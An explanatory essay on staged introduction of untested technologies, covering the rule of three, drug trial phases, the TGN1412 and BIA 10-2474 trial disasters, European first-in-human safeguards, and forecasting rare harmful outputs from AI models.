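# Staged evaluation of AI deployments that have no track record, and what medicine's first-of-kind procedures can teach

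## Judging a technology that has no track record

Staged evaluation means introducing something new to a few people or tasks first, checking the results, and then expanding its use. Medicine does this with drugs, operations and transplants that nobody has tried on a human before. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted parts of the practice for models whose abilities have no close precedent. In both fields, someone has to decide whether to go ahead when much of the evidence needed to settle the decision can come only from going ahead.

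A first-of-kind deployment puts a capability with no track record into real use. An exposure is any occasion on which the new technology could cause harm, such as one dose, one operation, or one action by an AI system. A useful record includes the number of exposures as well as the number of harms, because three injuries in ten operations call for a very different decision than three in ten thousand.

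### What "no prior data" means

Some evidence almost always exists about a technology with no track record. Toxicologists test a drug on animals before the first volunteer takes it, and developers test an AI model on many questions before the first customer uses it. But nobody yet has experience of the technology in ordinary use, with the people and conditions it will actually meet. The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, defines a technology as experimental if there is "only limited operational experience" with it, so that nobody can straightforwardly judge its social benefits and risks from experience. Simulations and laboratory work provide some evidence, but they leave large uncertainties that often shrink only after the technology has entered society.

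A new bridge of a known design falls outside the definition. It has no record of its own, because no lorry has crossed it, but engineers can use the record of similar bridges, which makes it a new instance of a known kind. Google Glass, a small computer worn as spectacles, fell inside the definition because similar products provided much less of a record to use.

The line between experimental and proven technology is blurry. Cleveland State University's textbook *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* treats being experimental as a matter of degree and allows that even a new bridge may be experimental to some extent. Van de Poel himself gives nuclear power as a hard case. Engineers have more than fifty years of experience running reactors, which is plenty for some purposes but very little for judging waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. So it helps to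 ask which harm the experience covers, and over how long, before calling a technology proven.

Van de Poel addresses the control dilemma, a problem described by David Collingridge. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Better prediction helps in the early stage, but surprises remain likely. Van de Poel prefers to treat the technology's introduction as an experiment and to run it responsibly. Those running it would exhaust laboratory and field tests first, monitor what happens, remain able and willing to stop, and scale up deliberately. These are four of sixteen conditions, most of which van de Poel adapted from medicine's codes for research on human beings, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki.

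### How drugs and AI models reach their users

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The developer first runs laboratory and animal studies to check whether the drug could cause serious harm. It then sends the FDA the animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for the first human study, and the agency has 30 days to object. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people over several months to learn how much the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, tests whether the drug works, and supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25–30% the third, so six or seven of every hundred drugs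 that start phase 1 pass all three. Monitoring continues after approval because, as Biotility's *drug development overview* explains, safety information cannot be complete at that point. The phases follow this order because earlier results should shape later studies, which the FDA's *E8(R1) General Considerations for Clinical Studies* (2022) calls the "cardinal logic" of the process. The same guidance describes the phases as a convention that developers may overlap or combine.

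To train the kind of AI model behind a chatbot, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, until it predicts large bodies of text well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Tests before release use exam-like questions, fixed prompts that ask for dangerous information, and red-teaming, in which people or other AI models try to provoke bad behaviour. Some developers also run a beta test with a small group of users. After release, the developer watches for misuse and failures, and can patch, restrict or withdraw the model. The scale is very different from that of a drug trial. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions of queries a day.

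The stages of the two paths also do not match one to one. Volunteers in a phase 1 trial take the drug, whereas usually nobody outside the laboratory acts on the answers a model gives in testing. Most AI testing is therefore closer to animal studies than to phase 1, and the beta test, where there is one, is the closest equivalent to a first trial in people.

### The rule of three

Suppose the first stage goes well and nobody comes to harm. How much has anyone learned?

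Let each exposure cause harm with probability *p*, and let the exposures be independent, so that one outcome does not change the odds of the next (a condition that many copies of one AI model may well break). A single exposure passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less believable a clean run becomes. Take "barely believable" to mean a chance of one in twenty, and the largest *p* that survives is the solution of

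(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, and Eypasch (1995) recommended it to surgeons for *n* above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. It is close even at *n* = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

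After 250 harmless exposures, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, which is one injury in every 83 uses. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 exposures, all harmless. The same arithmetic gives the size of trial that would probably catch a known danger. According to a post on the BMJ blogs, a trial needs 3,000 subjects for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000.

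Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 120 in 1,000, depending on the series. Eypasch thought it premature, perhaps irresponsible, to call a technique the method of choice based on one such series.

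Drug regulators routinely work with such ceilings. The FDA guideline *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions. About 1,500 people are expected to have taken such a drug in trials, 100 of them for at least a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the guideline gives a yearly rate of probably no higher than 3%, the same figure the rule of three gives. It also states that trials before approval are not expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

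Practice varies a good deal around that figure. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) looked at 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023 and counted how many people had received each one before approval. The table lists their medians beside the trial sizes above and shows how large a risk could remain undetected in each case even with a spotless record.

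| Exposures, all harmless | Where that number occurs | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 | A phase 1 drug trial | 15% to 3% |
| 333 | Median EU medicine for a rare disease | 0.9%, or 1 in 111 |
| 1,787 | Median for other EU medicines | 0.17%, or about 1 in 600 |
| 9,772 | Median EU vaccine | 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | Larger than any of these | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

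Vaccines get the biggest trials, which makes sense because healthy people take them in enormous numbers. Overall, though, medicines are being tested on fewer people. Bouwman and colleagues found a median of roughly 1,900 people per medicine in 2011 and generally fewer than 900 from 2017 on. American rules may reduce the number further. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) sets out a policy of normally requiring one main trial instead of two. Unless that trial is larger, fewer people will have taken the drug when the agency decides whether to approve it.

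The gap between test and use is much larger for an AI model. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test queries and sees no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million dangerous answers a day for a model that handles a billion queries daily. The rate is probably far lower, but the test cannot show that.

"Probably far lower" is a judgement from outside the count, and statisticians have disagreed about how much weight to give such judgements. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that the rule of three ignores too much of what is already known. In its example, reworked from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. The rule of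 three puts the ceiling at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, but nobody believed beforehand that the new agent was likely to be that much worse. If a doctor takes the old agent's rate as a best guess and is 95% confident that the new rate is below five times that, the same 167 patients bring the ceiling down to 0.11%.

That sixteenfold difference comes entirely from the record of a predecessor. Unlike a new instance of a known kind, a first-of-kind deployment can draw on such a record only by argument from animals, mechanisms or loosely similar cases, if at all. Starting from a neutral assumption doesn't solve the problem. Winkler and colleagues tried several standard assumptions that statisticians use to represent knowing nothing, and for the 167 patients these gave ceilings from almost zero to 1.8%. With only ten patients, the range stretched to 24%. When there are few cases and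 no events, the ceiling depends mostly on the starting assumption. For a first-of-kind case, the rule of three seems the safer default, if only because it doesn't depend on a resemblance that may turn out to be false.

The rule of three gives a ceiling, which should not be used in later calculations as if it were the best estimate. The newborn daughter of one of those statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three ceiling for the false-alarm rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. Using the statisticians' best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious figure had understated the chance that she was ill.

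A doctor can give a patient a first dose only once, but an AI developer can put the same query to a model a thousand times and count how often the bad answer comes up. Jones and colleagues call this fraction the query's elicitation probability. A query that looks harmless on one try may have a probability of, say, 1 in 500, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't record. The researchers converted each probability *q* into a score, −log(−log *q*), and found that the highest scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to predict the worst query in a much larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

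A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is loose by most standards, but it is far more informative than knowing only that a test found no failures. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, which is a serious weakness for new capabilities because users may well ask for things that no tester thought of. The forecast also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test, because it comes from a line fitted to only ten points.

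### Why stages limit harm, and when they fail to

If testing cannot rule out harm, the next best thing is to keep the harm small until somebody notices it. The expected number of injuries before a halt is roughly

harm rate × exposures per day × days until someone notices and stops.

Before launch, nobody knows the harm rate or how long harm will take to detect, which depends mostly on the kind of harm and how closely people are watching. But those deploying the technology can choose the number of exposures per day. A stage gate is a condition set in advance that must hold before exposure widens. It keeps daily exposures low while the harm rate and detection delay are still unknown.

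Suppose a drug injures 1 user in 200, ten days after a single dose, and its maker stops giving it at the first injury. If the maker starts with 10,000 doses a day, the first injuries appear on day 10. By then 100,000 people have taken the drug, and about 500 of them are injured or soon will be. If the maker starts with 100 doses a day instead, the first person to be injured takes the drug on day 2, on average, and falls ill on day 12. By then 1,200 people have taken it, and about 6 of them are injured or soon will be. The smaller launch reveals the problem two days later, but it injures about one-eightieth as many people.

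A slow start is worthwhile because injuries take time to appear. If they appeared at once and the first one stopped all dosing, the expected toll would be one injury at any pace, since a dose is equally risky whenever it is given. A slower pace reduces the number of doses people take between the first harmful one and the decision to stop. Real delays also tend to be longer than the biology alone would suggest, because people fall ill for many reasons and one injury may not convince anyone that the drug was to blame. According to the FDA guideline, the cause is harder to identify without a comparison group.

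A stage can also be too small to reveal a rare danger. If the hypothetical drug injured 1 user in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of producing no injuries, and the maker would then widen use in good faith.

Delayed harms are a bigger problem still, because even a fairly large first stage can miss them. Suppose another hypothetical drug injures 1 user in 100, a high rate, but the injury takes two years to appear. The maker treats 1,000 people at the outset, watches them until day 100 and finds no injuries. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 0.3%. The true rate is more than three times that, and the rule has failed only because the injuries have not had time to appear. The maker then launches the drug, and 1,000 new people a day start taking it. On day 730 the first patients fall ill. By then another 630,000 people have taken the drug, and about 6,300 of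 them will be injured, along with 10 from the first stage. Had the maker skipped the stage and launched at full pace on the first day, about 7,300 people would have been injured. The stage detected nothing, and it spared around 1,000 people only because it delayed the launch by 100 days.

Delaying wider release for the full two years would have limited the toll to 10. It would also have kept the drug from everyone it might have helped in the meantime, and nobody could have known at day 100 that two years was the right wait. The FDA guideline is a compromise based on experience with earlier drugs. It recommends studying 300 to 600 patients over six months, because most harmful reactions first appear within a few months, and 100 patients over a year, because a few appear later. The hypothetical drug would have passed both checks.

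## Two drug trials that injured their first volunteers

Small first stages offer little protection against harms that are rare or slow to appear, but they should work well for a drug that injures almost everyone within hours or days. Two European trials of such drugs still seriously harmed volunteers. In London in 2006, an antibody called TGN1412 left six healthy men critically ill within 16 hours. In Rennes in 2016, a drug called BIA 10-2474 killed one healthy volunteer and injured several others. Both were first-in-human trials, the first studies to give the drug to people, and regulators had approved both. In each trial, a few decisions about doses, timing and when to stop made the harm much worse than it needed to be.

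### TGN1412, London, March 2006

T cells are white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. To become active, a T cell normally needs a signal through its T-cell receptor, which recognises foreign material, and a confirming signal through a surface protein called CD28. The antibody TGN1412 activated T cells through CD28 alone. In animal studies, this type of antibody mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system, so it seemed a possible treatment for diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. TeGenero, the German company that developed TGN1412, hoped to use it to treat rheumatoid arthritis, multiple sclerosis and leukaemia.

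On 13 March 2006, eight men took part in the trial at a unit that Parexel, a contract research company, ran on the premises of Northwick Park Hospital. Six received TGN1412 and two received saline. Staff started a new infusion every ten minutes from 8 a.m., so the last man's began about 70 minutes after the first man's. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who later treated the men, reports that the earliest severe headache came 50 minutes after infusion. The first man could therefore have been ill before the last infusion began, and *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010), a review of the drug's development, states that he was.

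Within an hour of infusion, the typical blood level of tumour necrosis factor, a protein that drives inflammation, had risen from about 3 picograms per millilitre to 1,760. This was the start of a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release so many signalling proteins (cytokines) that they damage the body's organs. The men had headaches, shivering and back pain, then nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea. By about four hours their blood pressure was dropping, and fevers of 39.5 to 40 °C followed. At five hours one man showed signs of respiratory failure. Staff gave the first steroids half an hour later. At eight hours they took blood samples and sent them to a laboratory elsewhere, as the trial protocol specified, so they had no results as the men got worse. The samples showed that lymphocytes, the group of white cells that includes T cells, had fallen by 97%.

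Twelve hours after infusion, one man could not get enough oxygen even with a mask, and doctors put him on a ventilator and moved him to intensive care. They moved the other five at about 16 hours because they feared the same rapid decline. All six had damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal clotting, and needed a machine to filter their blood. Everyone survived, but the sickest man spent 21 days in intensive care, and tissue died on his fingers and all his toes. Regulators tested the same batch of the drug and found no contamination and no error in how it was made or given.

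All six men had back pain within 95 minutes and falling blood pressure within 280 minutes. If staff had treated one man and watched him for five hours, they would have had ample reason not to treat the other five.

The British government set up an Expert Scientific Group under Professor Gordon Duff to draw lessons from the trial. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the group recommended that in trials of this type one person should receive the first dose, and no one else should be treated until any reaction has had time to develop. Trial designers call this sentinel dosing. The group's final report made 22 recommendations (Wilkinson, 2006, *Duff reports on clinical trial safety*).

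### Two ways to set a first dose

The men received 0.1 milligrams of antibody per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg). Monkeys had tolerated 500 times that dose once a week for four weeks. Sims, of the drug company AstraZeneca, retraced how the men's dose was calculated in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. Toxicologists start with the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals, which was 50 mg/kg for TGN1412. They convert it to a human equivalent, usually by body surface area, which gave 16 mg/kg. They then divide by a safety factor of at least ten. TeGenero used a factor of 160, which gave the dose of 0.1 mg/kg.

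This method offers little protection, even with a large safety factor, if a dose is harmless in monkeys only because the drug hardly works in them.

The alternative is to estimate the smallest dose expected to have any effect in a human, called the minimum anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL. Sims estimated it for TGN1412 in two ways. One used a laboratory experiment in which human T cells multiplied when exposed to 0.1 micrograms per millilitre of the mouse antibody that TeGenero had adapted to make TGN1412. An adult has about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, so a dose of 0.25 mg would produce that concentration.

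Sims's other estimate used receptor occupancy, the share of CD28 molecules with antibody attached. If *C* is the antibody's concentration and *K* is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, the share is roughly

*C* / (*C* + *K*).

For TGN1412, *K* is 1.88 nanomolar. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg gives a *C* of 18.7 nanomolar, so the antibody would immediately occupy about 90% of the receptors. That can be a reasonable first dose for a drug that blocks its receptor, but TGN1412 activated its receptor, and Sims considered an occupancy below 10% more appropriate for such drugs. An occupancy of 10% requires a *C* of only 0.21 nanomolar.

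| Basis for the first dose | Working | First dose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless monkey dose, with the usual minimum safety factor | 50 → 16 → divide by 10 | 1.6 mg/kg |
| Harmless monkey dose, as TeGenero used it | 50 → 16 → divide by 160 | 0.1 mg/kg |
| Lowest concentration at which human T cells multiplied | 0.25 mg in a 70 kg adult | about 0.003 mg/kg |
| 10% of CD28 receptors occupied | 0.21 nanomolar in plasma | about 0.001 mg/kg |

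The safety margin for TeGenero's dose was sixteen times the usual minimum, but the dose was still a hundred times higher than the lowest estimate based on the drug's effects. Attarwala says the London dose was based partly on the MABEL approach. This is hard to reconcile with Sims's reconstruction, in which every step starts from the monkey data, or with the fact that the dose fills nine in ten receptors.

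A lower starting dose would not have made TGN1412 safe because, as Sims pointed out, a trial that keeps raising its dose eventually reaches doses with real effects. If the trial had begun at 0.001 mg/kg and tripled the dose each time, it would have reached 0.081 mg/kg, close to the dose the men received, in four steps. Each step would have given staff a chance to notice mild symptoms, if the drug produced them before severe ones. Low starting doses also require more time and volunteers, and a seriously ill patient gains nothing from a dose too small to work.

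### Why the animals stayed well

TeGenero chose macaques for its safety studies because TGN1412 binds their CD28 about as strongly as it binds human CD28. The company believed that the outer part of CD28 was identical in the two species. Attarwala notes that the company's trial documents cited no evidence for this, and that other researchers later reported differences of up to 4% in the part where the antibody attaches.

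Later laboratory work suggests that it mattered more which T cells carry CD28 in each species. According to *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*, the human cells that release cytokines in response to the drug are mainly effector memory T cells, which develop after exposure to infection. Human T cells keep CD28 when they become effector memory cells, but macaque T cells lose it. The drug could therefore bind to many T cells in a macaque without binding to the type that causes the harm in humans.

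Laboratory rodents were no better a guide. They live in such clean conditions that they do not develop these memory cells. Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues (2009), in *Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice*, found that regulatory T cells, which TeGenero hoped to multiply in patients, also protected mice. They gave mice an equivalent antibody against mouse CD28, and cytokines stayed at harmless levels. When they removed the regulatory T cells first, the same antibody caused a surge of inflammatory cytokines in the blood.

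Tests on human blood could also mislead. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells* explains that T cells react to TGN1412 only after recent contact with other cells in the body's tissues, so those circulating in the blood do not respond. Researchers eventually got a strong reaction from human white blood cells by fixing the antibody to a surface, a method that *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes.

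TeGenero could not have known most of this in March 2006, but it knew a cytokine reaction was possible. Its brochure for investigators mentioned the risk, and three existing antibody drugs had caused similar reactions in a small number of patients. The Expert Scientific Group concluded that the antibody had acted on its intended target, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. The group also saw an inherent hazard in drugs that act specifically on one species, because their effects will be weaker in other animals.

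The antibody later returned to trials under the name TAB08. Researchers gave healthy volunteers very low doses and saw a rise in interleukin-10, a cytokine that indicates regulatory T cell activity. Trials in patients with rheumatoid arthritis followed, according to *In or out of control*, a review of such treatments. The review describes TAB08 as a re-engineered version, whereas *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells* treats it as the same antibody renamed. If it is the same antibody, a drug that nearly killed six men had a tolerable dose, and that dose produced the effect TeGenero wanted.

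### BIA 10-2474, Rennes, January 2016

BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Bial, a Portuguese company, hoped that raising anandamide levels would relieve nerve pain. Other companies had already developed about ten FAAH inhibitors. Many were disappointing as treatments, but none had caused this kind of harm. A statistician who started from the record of similar drugs, as Winkler and colleagues recommend, would have expected BIA 10-2474 to be fairly safe.

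Bial hired Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, to run the trial. In the first part, each volunteer took a single dose. Each of the eight groups had six people on the drug and two on placebo, and the dose rose from 0.25 mg in the first group to 100 mg in the last. In every group, one person on the drug and one on placebo took their dose before the rest. Nobody in this part of the trial suffered serious harm.

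In the next part, volunteers took the drug daily for ten days. The planned doses were 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 mg, again with six people on the drug and two on placebo in each group. This time everyone in a group started together. Raising the dose in steps like this, with a review before each increase, is called dose escalation. The groups up to 20 mg finished without serious harm. By then 84 people had taken the drug, including 12 in a separate study of the effect of food. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk of serious harm would be 3.6%, but only for the doses those people had taken.

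The 50 mg group started on 6 January 2016. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one volunteer went into hospital in a serious condition. At 8 a.m. the next day, the other five took their sixth dose. Biotrial had not yet seen the results of the volunteer's brain scan and did not at first think the drug could be responsible. It halted the trial that afternoon, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Pas de cause identifiée mais trois manquements majeurs*. The other five also went into hospital over the following days.

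The first volunteer was brain-dead three days after the symptoms began. Four of the others also had symptoms, and one had none that doctors could attribute to the drug. Scans of four of the six showed similar damage on both sides of the brain, in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the pons, part of the brainstem. Two survivors still had problems with memory or coordination when they left hospital. Kerbrat and colleagues later published details of four of the six volunteers. According to HealthDay's *Severe neurologic disorder with administration of BIA 10-2474* (2016), three of the four had a rapidly worsening neurological illness that began on the fifth day of dosing.

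Nobody can tell how much the sixth dose contributed to the injuries. The volunteer who died had taken only five. But Biotrial would have lost almost nothing by postponing the morning dose while it found out what was wrong.

### What the French inquiries found

France's medicines agency, ANSM, which had authorised the trial, asked an independent committee of scientists to look for the cause. The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016) attributes the injuries to the drug itself, and most probably to its effects on something other than FAAH. The researchers had expected from the animal data to need 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely in a human, but 5 mg blocked nearly all of it in the volunteers. At 50 mg, most of the drug had no FAAH left to act on. The drug was also not very selective, because it affected other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration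 that blocked FAAH, compared with around 14,000 times for a similar drug from Pfizer.

The body also cleared the drug less efficiently at high doses. From 20 mg a day upwards, exposure rose faster than the dose, and blood levels in some of the 50 mg group were still rising on the fifth and sixth days. Gradual build-up in the brain would explain why people could safely take a single dose of 100 mg but not 50 mg a day. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators also concluded that the harm was specific to this molecule. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm.

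Bial had tested the drug on four animal species, at doses far above those planned for people. A recent review, *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, highlights deaths among these animals, and unsteadiness and weakness even below toxic doses. The committee knew of the deaths and of nerve damage in a few animals on very high doses, but found nothing that should have ruled out a human trial. It warned that anyone who searches a large file of animal data after an accident will probably find something that seems to explain it. That warning seems fair, though the committee also found that other FAAH inhibitors had done better in animals.

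It mainly criticized the doses. The top dose of 100 mg looked reasonable from the animal data, but the volunteers' results showed that it was at least 20 times what the drug needed to work, and nobody revised the plan. The daily dose doubled at each step up to 20 mg and then rose by a factor of 2.5, so the steepest increase came where the committee thought the trial should have slowed down. Test results also took time to arrive. The latest blood-level data available before the 50 mg group started came from the 10 mg group, so they could not show the faster rise in exposure that began at 20 mg. The protocol's stopping rule, a result named in advance that halts a trial, required severe reactions in four of the eight people in a group. Since two of the eight were on placebo, this would normally have meant severe reactions in four of the six on the drug.

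France's inspectorate of social affairs, IGAS (2016), saw no reason to question the authorisation, because the protocol broke no rule or recommendation then in force. But it judged that the protocol gave the volunteers too little protection. It also identified three major failings, listed in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*. Biotrial did not check on the first volunteer's condition in time. It gave the others the next morning's dose without telling them what had happened or asking them to confirm their consent. Bial and Biotrial were slow to inform the authorities.

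### The safeguards in the European guideline

When the Rennes trial began, the European Union (EU) already had a guideline on first-in-human trials, which the European Medicines Agency had issued in 2007 because of TGN1412. BIA 10-2474 did not count as a high-risk drug under its criteria. After Rennes, the agency rewrote the guideline, and the new version, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018. *Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications* still treats it as Europe's key text for trials that combine several early studies.

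When setting the first dose, the company responsible for a trial must now consider the highest dose that did not harm animals and the lowest dose expected to have an effect. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug becomes active. The agency also encourages tests on human cells and asks companies to justify their choice of animal. These measures address the London trial, where a comparison of binding strength had made the monkeys look more relevant than they were.

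**Highest dose.** The company must set a maximum exposure in advance, which limits how much of the drug reaches the blood. This limit should take into account the dose at which the drug has fully blocked or activated its target, since a larger dose can bring no further benefit. In Rennes that dose was around 5 mg. The guideline allows higher exposures in healthy volunteers if the company can justify them scientifically.

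The protocol must state the largest permitted increase between doses. Increases should be smaller when the drug's effects rise steeply with dose, or when exposure may be rising faster than the dose. Both conditions applied to BIA 10-2474. Before volunteers receive repeated doses, single doses should have produced the exposure that repeated dosing is expected to reach. That check might not have helped in Rennes, where volunteers had taken single doses of 100 mg without serious harm.

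**Sentinel dosing** means giving the drug to one person before the rest of the group, alongside one person on placebo if the trial uses placebo. The agency expects this for repeated doses as well as single ones. In London it would probably have limited the injuries to one man. In Rennes the benefit would have depended on how far ahead the sentinel started. With a one-day lead, the other five would have taken four doses each by the evening the first volunteer fell ill. With a four-day lead, they would have taken only one. The sentinel would also have had to be someone who fell ill early, and one of the six had no clear symptoms. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) describes a forum where industry groups discussed using sentinels in repeated-dose trials.

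Staff should not start the next dose until they have treated the group on the dose immediately below and reviewed the results. The agency allows some gaps in the blood-level data but no delay in safety data. It also tells reviewers to look at the highest exposure in any individual, since an average can hide the person most at risk. Under this rule, the people in Rennes deciding whether to go to 50 mg would have had the 20 mg results.

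Trials in healthy volunteers must now stop dosing after one serious reaction that is at least possibly due to the drug, or after two severe but non-serious reactions in the same group. This rule replaces the kind of threshold used in Rennes, where half the group had to react severely. It still relies on someone's judgement about the cause, and on the evening of 10 January Biotrial did not think the drug was a possible cause. Pausing dosing after any unexplained hospital admission would avoid that problem but would cause some false alarms.

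**Communication and emergency care.** If a serious safety problem emerges, the company must tell investigators and participants before the next planned dose. It must also report any unexpected serious reaction in a healthy volunteer to the authorities without undue delay. These duties correspond closely to the failings IGAS found. Trial units need immediate access to resuscitation equipment and trained staff, a nearby intensive care unit, and an agreed procedure for transferring patients. The agency lists cytokine storms among the emergencies units must be ready for. Such readiness in London might have brought the men into intensive care sooner.

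The French committee observed that the Rennes trial had followed the existing rules, and complained of "the supremacy of rules over common sense and scientific logic". The new guideline turns much of that common sense into rules, but companies still decide how uncertain they are about their own drug.

### Two disasters in about 3,100 trials

European regulators have counted roughly 3,100 first-in-human trials in the EU. Two of them were disasters, a rate of about 1 in 1,550. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 430 to 1 in 13,000. The count of disasters also excludes any trial whose injuries were too mild to become widely known.

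The rate has to be per trial because the risks to volunteers in the same group are not independent. A drug that is dangerous at a given dose will probably hurt several of the people who take that dose. Sentinel dosing takes advantage of this, since one person's reaction is a good indication of how the others would react.

These disasters are so rare that it is hard to show that the 2017 guideline works. Even if it had no effect, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of no disaster in another 3,100 trials. The case for the guideline rests mainly on the two accidents, where we can see which decision exposed which people and what a different decision would have changed.

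### What the safeguards depend on

All of these measures depend on researchers being able to measure the dose and on a lower dose being safer. Otherwise, researchers cannot choose a cautious starting dose or raise it in small steps. In the Rennes trial, the amount of drug in the blood rose faster than the amount in the capsules, which showed that milligrams alone can be a poor measure. The European guideline therefore sets most of its limits in terms of exposure, which staff can check with a blood test.

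The harm also has to appear while staff are still watching and before many more people have taken the drug. London's volunteers fell ill within 90 minutes and those in Rennes within about a week. The harm from fialuridine, an American hepatitis B drug that Attarwala also reviews, took much longer to appear. In an early study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and researchers found no liver damage. In the next trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients then developed severe liver damage. Five of them died and the other two survived only with transplants. A sentinel patient would have helped only if the researchers had waited more than three months before treating anyone else.

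Finally, testing a drug on a small group limits the harm only if the harm stays with the people who take the drug. In Rennes the two volunteers on placebo lived alongside the others, ate the same meals and stayed well. In London the drug could injure six people at most, because only six received it. If a treatment could give a patient a contagious infection, it could also endanger relatives and nurses who had never agreed to take part, and stopping the treatment would not necessarily stop the infection.

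## New operations: keyhole gallbladder surgery and synthetic windpipes

The European guideline covers drugs. When a surgeon invents an operation, there is no product for a regulator to license, and the surgeon can't start with a small fraction of the operation and work up, as with a drug dose. Implants and drugs used during the operation may need approval, but the operation itself usually needs only a qualified surgeon and a hospital that agrees. Research on people normally requires an ethics review, so whether the first operation gets one can depend on whether the surgeon calls it research or treatment. According to *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019), new operations have no equivalent of the internationally agreed path for evaluating new medicines.

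Operations are also harder to test than drugs. The *Practical guide to the Idea, Development and Exploration stages* (2016), written for surgical researchers, gives several reasons. Surgeons change a new technique as they use it, they get better with practice, and some do it better than others. Patients and doctors also often have strong preferences, so they are reluctant to let chance decide who gets which treatment.

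A drug's molecule stays the same throughout its trials, but a new operation can change many times. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* (Olivier, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 studies of new procedures and devices and found 425 reported changes, as many as 19 in a single study. Two-thirds were to the procedure, and the rest were to devices or the choice of patients. Surgeons make many more changes that they never write down.

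### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

The gallbladder stores bile, and surgeons often remove it when it contains painful stones. Until the late 1980s they did this through a large cut in the abdomen. In the keyhole version, the surgeon works through small cuts with long, narrow instruments, watches a flat video image, and never touches the tissue by hand. Gibbs and Auerbach report in *Learning Curves for New Procedures* that surgeons quickly came to prefer the new method although they had no good evidence that it was safe, and attribute its popularity largely to market forces.

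The main danger is an injury to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. A national survey of American surgical departments covering 77,604 keyhole operations found a rate of 0.6%, or more than 400 patients. Departments were reporting their own complications, so the true rate was probably higher. Gibbs and Auerbach note that even the reported rate was higher than for open surgery. After several deaths, New York State issued guidelines for hospitals on which surgeons should be allowed to do the operation.

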